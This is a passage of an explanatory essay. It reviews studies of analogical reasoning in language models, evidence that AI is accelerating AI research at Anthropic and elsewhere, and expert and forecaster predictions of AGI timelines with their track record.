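Language models can compare situations described in ordinary prose, so nobody has to translate them into logic first. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 outperformed the average student on letter-string problems and on "digit matrices", three-by-three grids of numbers with one entry missing. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed the digit-matrix effects with a different model, Mixtral-8x7B.

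GPT-3 did worse than the students at choosing which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. It solved the tumour problem when the prompt included the general's story. If the prompt also contained two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 needed a hint to consider the earlier stories, as many people do. When asked how to move gumballs between two bowls, it identified the parallels with a similar story but mostly proposed methods that made no mechanical sense.

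GPT-3 had seen the ordinary alphabet many times in training, so its success with letter strings might have depended on familiarity. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) found that GPT-3 did poorly with a shuffled alphabet while people still did well. Lewis and Mitchell's *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024) tested this more systematically by moving between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replacing letters with symbols. On simple problems, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The models did worse the more the alphabet was changed, while people did about equally well with every alphabet.

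Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in one variation of the digit matrices. When they moved the missing entry from its usual place in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% on the original version and 77% on the new one. However, on letter strings with three complications, such as reversed order or distracting letters, people scored only 26% and GPT-4 scored 20%.

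Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that GPT-4 had trouble with counting, not analogy. To apply a rule in a shuffled alphabet, a model must work out each letter's position. GPT-4 solved 22% of such problems by itself. When it could write and run code, which it used only to look up positions, it solved about as many as people did. This code-running version scored 22.5% when it was instructed not to run code.

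This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the right relation and then fail to apply it. Trouble with counting explains Lewis and Mitchell's results less well, because GPT-4 almost always named the next letter of an altered alphabet correctly in their checks, and moving the blank in a digit matrix doesn't involve an alphabet.

Tests of newer models have largely settled whether language models can solve these problems. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 problems each in one scrambled alphabet. Half the problems used sequences of neighbouring letters, and half used letters two places apart.

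| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People scored 51.5% on the harder half in Webb's study. The weaker models still perform unevenly. When the letters were two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of sequences that contained one wrong letter, although its average score was respectable.

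### ConceptARC and unintended rules

A model may solve a single puzzle without understanding the idea behind it. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore tests each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten ARC-style puzzles, each of which has three test grids. With three guesses per grid, people solved 83% to 97% of the grids, depending on the concept, and GPT-4 solved 3% to 33%.

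Two years later, OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 73% for people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, also asked for the rule behind each answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size and then by the numbers that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

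The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the models received grids of numbers while people saw colours. People might also use the numbers if they saw nothing else, and for about 19% of their correct answers they gave either no rule or one too unclear to classify. When the models received pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. When it could run code, o3 solved only 29% of the grids but described the intended rule for 40%.

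An unintended rule does the most harm when it fails on new cases. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested for such failures with 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best downloadable model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids but got all ten right in only 23% of the puzzles. If it had solved either all or none of the grids in each puzzle, it would have got all ten right in about 63% of the puzzles. Many of its rules were probably only partly correct, though mistakes in applying a correct rule would produce the same pattern.

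People usually need only three examples to solve one of these puzzles. A small network with 18 million parameters, trained from scratch on the puzzles, solved 18% of the test grids when it had three examples per puzzle and 77% when it had 24.

### Whether neural networks have absorbed analogy

Neural networks now learn much of what the designers of older analogical programs had to specify. A trained network turns each picture or word into a list of numbers, and things that are alike in ways that matter to its task get similar lists. These lists provide a measure of similarity that nobody had to choose by hand, and they avoid much of the trouble with raw dimensions. Webb and colleagues point out that attention in a transformer also compares lists of numbers in pairs, much as a kernel does.

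Networks seem to represent some relations too. Mondorf and colleagues examined the list of numbers that Qwen3.5-27B produced for each whole puzzle. In 73% of comparisons, a puzzle's list was closer to that of a puzzle needing the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than to that of a puzzle needing a different one. Chance would give 50%, and the figure was still 72% when the puzzles looked alike. However, the experiment didn't establish that the model uses this grouping to find its answers.

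Domingos makes the stronger claim that any network trained by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method, is approximately a kernel machine. A network with one parameter shows why. It multiplies its input by w, which starts at zero, and trains on one example, in which the input 2 should give 6. Whenever training raises w slightly, the answer for 2 rises by twice that amount and the answer for 5 by five times that amount. When the answer for 2 reaches 6, the answer for 5 reaches 15.

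In a larger network, each training example likewise changes the answer to a new question x according to how far both depend on the same parameters:

dy(x)/dt = −Σ Lᵢ′ × ( ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) )

The left side is how fast the answer to x changes during training. Lᵢ′ is how fast the loss rises as the answer to example i increases, and ∇y lists how strongly each parameter affects an answer. The product in brackets is large when the same parameters matter to both x and the example. With these changes added up over training, the network's final answer is its original answer plus a contribution from every example. This sum has the form of a kernel machine.

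Domingos concludes that deep learning mostly memorises examples and compares new cases with them, which would help explain why networks can become unreliable far from their training data. But the weights in his formula change with the question, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, and how well the result holds for the small steps used in practice is an open question, as it is for some variants of gradient descent. The proof also assumes a fixed set of examples with known answers, while reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts.

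The theorem describes how examples shape a network, but even where it holds, it doesn't limit what the network can learn to do or confine it to what it has memorised. The one-parameter network, trained only on the input 2, correctly extends "multiply by three" to 5. The kernel also depends on how the parameters change throughout training, so learning helps determine which cases count as similar.

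Analogy from experience is harder for current models. Webb and colleagues noted that people can search their memories for a situation that resembles the present one, while GPT-3 could no longer use the general's story once it left the context. Without continual learning or a harness that saves the details, a modern model can't compare today's problem with last month's project either.

### Hofstadter and Mitchell today

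Hofstadter has long held that analogy is the core of thinking, and for years he doubted that neural networks were close to it. In 2022, after GPT-3 gave confident answers to nonsensical questions, he wrote in *The Economist* that it had no idea how little it understood. A year later, he said in an interview that recent progress had shaken some of his deepest beliefs and that AI might soon far surpass people. His reversal is striking because he had been so committed to the opposite view, but it is an expert's judgement rather than the result of a new test.

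Mitchell remains more cautious. She, Beger and colleagues argue that high accuracy is not enough to establish humanlike abstraction, and that models need to grasp the concepts people use to generalise well and explain themselves to us. Under definitions of AGI based on the work a system can do, an unhumanlike rule is a problem only if it leads to mistakes or makes the work too hard to check. Gemini's sorting rule did lead to a mistake, but that study tested models from 2025, so it can't show how often a model such as GPT-6 Astra still relies on such rules.

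## Whether AI that does AI research removes the barriers

Several of the barriers to AGI are unsolved research problems, such as getting a network to keep learning after training, or to learn from as little data as a child. AI may soon do much of the research on them. Better AI would then do the next round of research faster, and problems that might have taken people decades could be solved within a few years. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which progress that would take many years at the current rate happens in months.

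### When the feedback speeds up

Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the feedback speeds up only if AI improves faster than the problems get harder. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same work takes half the compute, so AI can do twice as much research on those chips.

Let r be the number of doublings of software efficiency that come from each doubling of cumulative research effort. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). AI now works twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes

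2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives these times:

| r | Second doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.7 years |

At r = 1.2, the formula implies infinite efficiency after 55 months, so it must stop holding before then. But several years of progress could still happen in one year even if r later falls to 1 or below.

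*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r at about 1, right on the borderline, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The data are poor, however, and one estimate cited in the paper has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1.

People still do part of the research, so a better model speeds it up less than the formula assumes. A model that could save three person-years by running a whole project alone saves much less if it has to wait for people's decisions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a broader condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning acceleration that would continue even if companies stopped adding chips and staff:

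r × u × s > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and s is the number of points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. They put s at 6.5. If r is 1, the feedback sustains itself only if u exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate from gains reported by engineers at AI companies that u has been around 9% and rising since coding agents appeared, so the feedback was real but not yet self-sustaining. If r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and AI has already passed it.

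### How much of the work AI already does

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In the filing, the figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times. Engineers are unlikely to have become almost six times as productive between spring and summer, so the volume of code is a poor guide to the pace of research. It may still give a rough minimum for the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents at least double what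 a researcher gets done.

Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. However, the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is no more reliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) has since reported that newer models probably speed programmers up, but that its trial no longer measures the effect reliably. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse.

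### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the pace of progress directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people's work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

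METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

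The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The first would mean that 1.9 exaggerates the change.

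METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

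The growth in AECI is public, but METR's reasons for the 80% are not, so outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers speed up.

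METR also disclosed limits on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access.

Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was close to METR's. In an August report, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had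 plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold, although catastrophic risk from them was low. Both estimates came from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

A single jump in Anthropic's scores, when it trained its much stronger Mythos models, explains part of the doubling but leaves a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump alone could explain the public models' scores, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart with both a jump and a change of slope. Progress after the jump was then 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later.

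Hiring could also explain the faster pace. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest factor. But Anthropic was already growing quickly before October 2025, so more staff can explain the change only if hiring sped up or the new people were unusually good.

nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak to have caused the first. If the same change of method explains both, AI's contribution could be far below 80%. The public data fit this account about as well as METR's, and METR itself thinks that other factors helped at first. Its claim is that AI explains why the faster pace has lasted, which is where the missing evidence matters most. Future scores should help to settle the question, since a one-time change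 of method would leave the trend straight, while growing help from AI should keep making it steeper.

Google DeepMind's experience also counts against a general speed-up. In October, the company reported no significant acceleration in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra compute and organisational investment.

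In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October report is better evidence because it is based on a measured trend, though the effect may have been too recent for the report to capture. Google's figures are also consistent with METR's lower estimate for all developers if AI has sped up research much more at some companies than at others.

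### From a doubled pace to 2027

A doubled pace of progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Progress comes from both software and training compute, and only software has sped up. If compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, doubling the pace means gaining the equivalent of 144 times the compute each year instead of 12. Compute still contributes a factor of four, so software has to contribute 36 instead of three, which means improving about 3.3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

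Software research in turn needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress depends on the square root of each, so a two- to threefold speed-up without more compute takes four to nine times the labour. Sustaining it takes still more, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates about ten times the labour, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. The match is encouraging, but METR's own trial showed that people can badly misjudge such figures.

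If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reached a similar forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the factor of 1.74 (2^0.8) that AI contributes if the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. The speedup is also five months ahead of their scenario.

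All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is an AI for which a company would rather give up all its human researchers than the AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, and so be able to automate all white-collar work, before 2028. Their methods give different dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

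| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that better software alone keeps speeding up progress | Some time in 2027 |
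| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement on dates is weaker support than it looks. Several rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace were only 1.3 times the old one, in which case the same arithmetic would lower AI's contribution to about 1.2. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

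The earliest date is also the most doubtful. In August, even the version of the project's model with the most aggressive assumptions gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that reached that speed-up and based their forecast on what happened next in them. This method works if the model was right about how AI speeds up research and wrong only about the numbers. If the model left out an important cause, those runs reached the speed-up for the wrong reason, and their later results are weak evidence. The forecasters haven't settled on an explanation for the model's error. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

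Most of the other methods extrapolate recent trends without assuming that automation will speed them up, so they could be right about 2027 even if the feedback never becomes self-sustaining.

### Experiments need chips

Most ideas for improving AI have to be tried before anyone knows whether they work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside final training runs. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and programming, and half waiting for experiments. AI that does the thinking and programming ten times as fast makes the whole process 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI can only double its speed. Under Cotra's square-root rule, by contrast, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research ten times as fast.

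Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from leading AI companies to estimate how far labour can replace compute. One version of the analysis suggested that labour can easily replace compute, but another, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter, suggested that it hardly can.

METR's result is better evidence on this point. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if labour has doubled the pace without faster growth in compute, the strictest views about bottlenecks must be wrong. In the waiting example, software research can triple in speed only if waiting originally took up no more than a third of the time. AI can also get more out of the same chips, as NVIDIA's AVO did by writing faster code for attention.

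Compute could still become the bottleneck later, which Davidson considers the most plausible version of the objection. As AI speeds up the rest of the work, waiting for compute takes up a larger share of the time. Many new methods also help only in very large training runs, which are limited by money and electricity. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

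Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. A rough calculation supports treating these separately. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from AI in the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Cotra's figure for November is twelvefold. On the trend that dprkay reads from METR's chart, about 29 points a year, Anthropic's models gained about 17 points in those seven months. Tripling over 17 points is a gain of about 7% a point, less than half the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration on Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate. Labour is also only part of research effort, which lowers the 7% further. These are informal reports, and a higher r would reduce the threshold, but they show that AI can speed up research a great deal without setting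 off self-sustaining acceleration. Even without it, Davidson still expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Choosing what to try

Limited compute makes research judgement more valuable. If a company has enough compute for 100 large experiments, a researcher whose ideas work one time in 20 will find about five improvements, while one whose ideas work one time in 50 will find about two. Thinking ten times as fast doesn't help the second researcher unless it leads to better choices of experiment.

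The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI's research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, and another that found weaknesses in how AI chooses ideas and carries them out. In the median run that Lifland and colleagues kept, AI's judgement matched a typical researcher's by September 2026, but they inferred this from the speed-up rather than testing it. METR's finding that AI can't yet make major contributions alone suggests that people still supply much of the judgement at Anthropic.

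AI models may get better at predicting which research ideas will succeed, because small experiments produce clear scores within hours and developers can train models on those results. Large training runs are harder to learn from because companies carry out few of them, and an idea that works in a small run may fail in a large one.

### Which barriers faster research can reach

The feedback requires AI to get better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AECI can't rule this out, because it measures well-specified tasks and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on more and more of its benchmarks. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, despite excellent benchmark results.

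Gains in a narrow area can also run out. If a piece of chip code already runs at 50% of the maximum possible speed, research can at most double its speed. If AI improves one necessary part of training but not another, the unimproved part eventually limits overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a burst of acceleration that stops unless AI learns to improve the other part too.

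Automated research is well suited to some of the barriers to AGI. O'Neill and colleagues studied forgetting in a model with only 4 billion parameters, and AI agents could run thousands of experiments of that size and score each one automatically. Researchers can also study learning from few examples in small experiments, by testing a new training method on a small network and a limited set of text. A breakthrough on either problem would help with work where data are scarce, including jobs that depend on knowledge only one employer has.

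Other barriers depend on events outside the laboratory. Strategic decisions in business can take years to show results, however fast AI does research. AI might find a way to learn such judgement from fewer results, or from simulations, but someone would still have to check that the method works in practice. Robots also have to try physical work in real homes and factories. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would therefore bring AGI closer under every definition, but AI could meet LEAP's test of non-physical work well before it reached HLMI, which includes every physical task.

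## What experts and forecasters expect, and how accurate they have been

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Six months before it published that forecast, the median expert on the LEAP panel put AGI in 2050. Some of the difference comes from different definitions and from the results of those six months, but much of it is real disagreement about how much work remains.

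### The forecasts side by side

AI Impacts ran the largest survey in October 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers, and published the results in 2026.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 panel report. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents who thought this could still expect AGI soon from other approaches.

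On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a public record, the median forecast in December 2024 was that AGI would arrive in 2031. To count as AGI in that forecast, an AI must be able to pass a two-hour conversation test, answer exam questions, write code and assemble a model car. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, reviewed surveys, forecasting platforms and models, and concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

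The most recent forecasts give the shortest timelines. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

| Asked or published | Who | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
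| October 2023 | AI Impacts survey | HLMI | 2047 (median) |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts survey | AI solves an open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median) |
| December 2024 | Metaculus | Four-part test, including a robot task | 2031 (median) |
| Late 2025 | Yarrow Bouchard | AGI that learns at least as efficiently as people | Well under 1 in 1,000 before the end of 2032 |
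| December 2025 | Negele and colleagues | AI that matches people at most economically useful mental work | 2030 to 2040, or earlier |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | LEAP's test of non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 (median) |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 2047 (median) |
| October 2026 | Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
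| November 2026 | Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, Hassabis said for years that AGI was five to ten years away, then early in 2026 said three to five. In February he proposed an "Einstein test" for AGI, in which an AI is given only what people knew before 1901 and must work out Einstein's 1905 discoveries, including special relativity, without hints. Hardly any professional at the 90th percentile could do that, so in this respect his standard is higher than LEAP's. His date is still about two decades earlier, and the difference in definitions can't explain that.

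### Why wording moves the answer by decades

Answers to the AI Impacts survey depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw answers. The median respondent gave a 30% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years, but a 2% chance of full automation of labour in the same period. Yet an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, as HLMI requires, should also be able to do every occupation.

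Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years between the forecasts for HLMI and for full automation in all three surveys they compared. They do not know the cause, but they point out that the questions differed in other ways. People asked about full automation first forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of hard cases that are easy to overlook when the question only mentions "every task". Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

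Asking for a year produces earlier forecasts than asking for a probability. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. One possible reason is that unsure people give a modest percentage whatever the date.

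The survey also asked researchers to estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If each area continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, or about 2042. That is close to the HLMI date but far from the date for full automation.

Adamczewski combined the two questions and got a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This is probably a fairer summary than 2047, which press reports quote far more often than 2116. But no single year represents these researchers well, since a quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

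Their answers also follow the news. The HLMI date moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

### What LEAP's 2050 means

LEAP's date is easy to misread, because 2050 is the median only if AGI arrives before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gives that an 80% chance. To get the overall chance by a given year, we multiply the two answers:

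| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An even chance lies halfway between 40% and 60%, and a straight line between those two points puts it around 2057.

Multiplying the medians of two separate questions can give a different result from taking the median of each expert's overall chance. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 100%. If it arrives before 2100, they put the chance of it coming by 2050 at 50%, 20% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 16% and 90%, with a median of 25%. The 2057 figure is therefore a rough guide to what the panel thinks, and could be off by years.

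The question is also about when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, and the system has to be commercially available. AGI that a company built and kept for its own use would not count. Agreement might also take a year or two to form, which matters much more for a date in 2028 than for one in the 2050s.

An earlier LEAP question asked experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, but a predicted share is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute later changed its wording.

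Critics also objected that even in the "slow" scenario, AI handles about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Panellists who expected less than that had to choose that scenario anyway. For the 2026 question about AGI, panellists gave a probability directly, which avoids both problems.

### Forecasts that failed

AI researchers have made overconfident predictions since the field began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do", and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists these along with Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of humanlike computers by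 about 2010.

More recent predictions have failed the same way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's claim that radiologists would soon be obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. Amodei's prediction, made in March 2025, was early but not completely wrong, since by September 2026 it was true at his own company, though not of programming in general.

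Neither collection can show how often forecasters get AI wrong, because the archive includes only failures and the ledger covers the loudest claims, which are unlikely to be typical. Any collection would also be biased, because AGI by any demanding definition has not arrived. Every predicted date that has passed was therefore too early, and a forecast that is too late can't be proven wrong until AGI exists.

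On narrower questions, where forecasts can prove too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, pessimists have done badly too. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a computer a hundred years to beat people at Go, and it took 19. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of 2054 for an AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

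### Scoring the last 18 months

Todd's October 2026 review compares forecasts from early 2025 onwards with what happened. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most of his own forecasts, which he includes in the review, also underestimated progress.

*AI 2027* is harder to score because many people took its title as a prediction. In this scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ widely. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2028 a 15% chance, and spreads the rest over the following decades, has 2027 as the most likely year but a median after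 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means events should move more slowly about four times in five.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% after more data came in by July. At 65%, the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 would take 51 months, ending in mid-2029.

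| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
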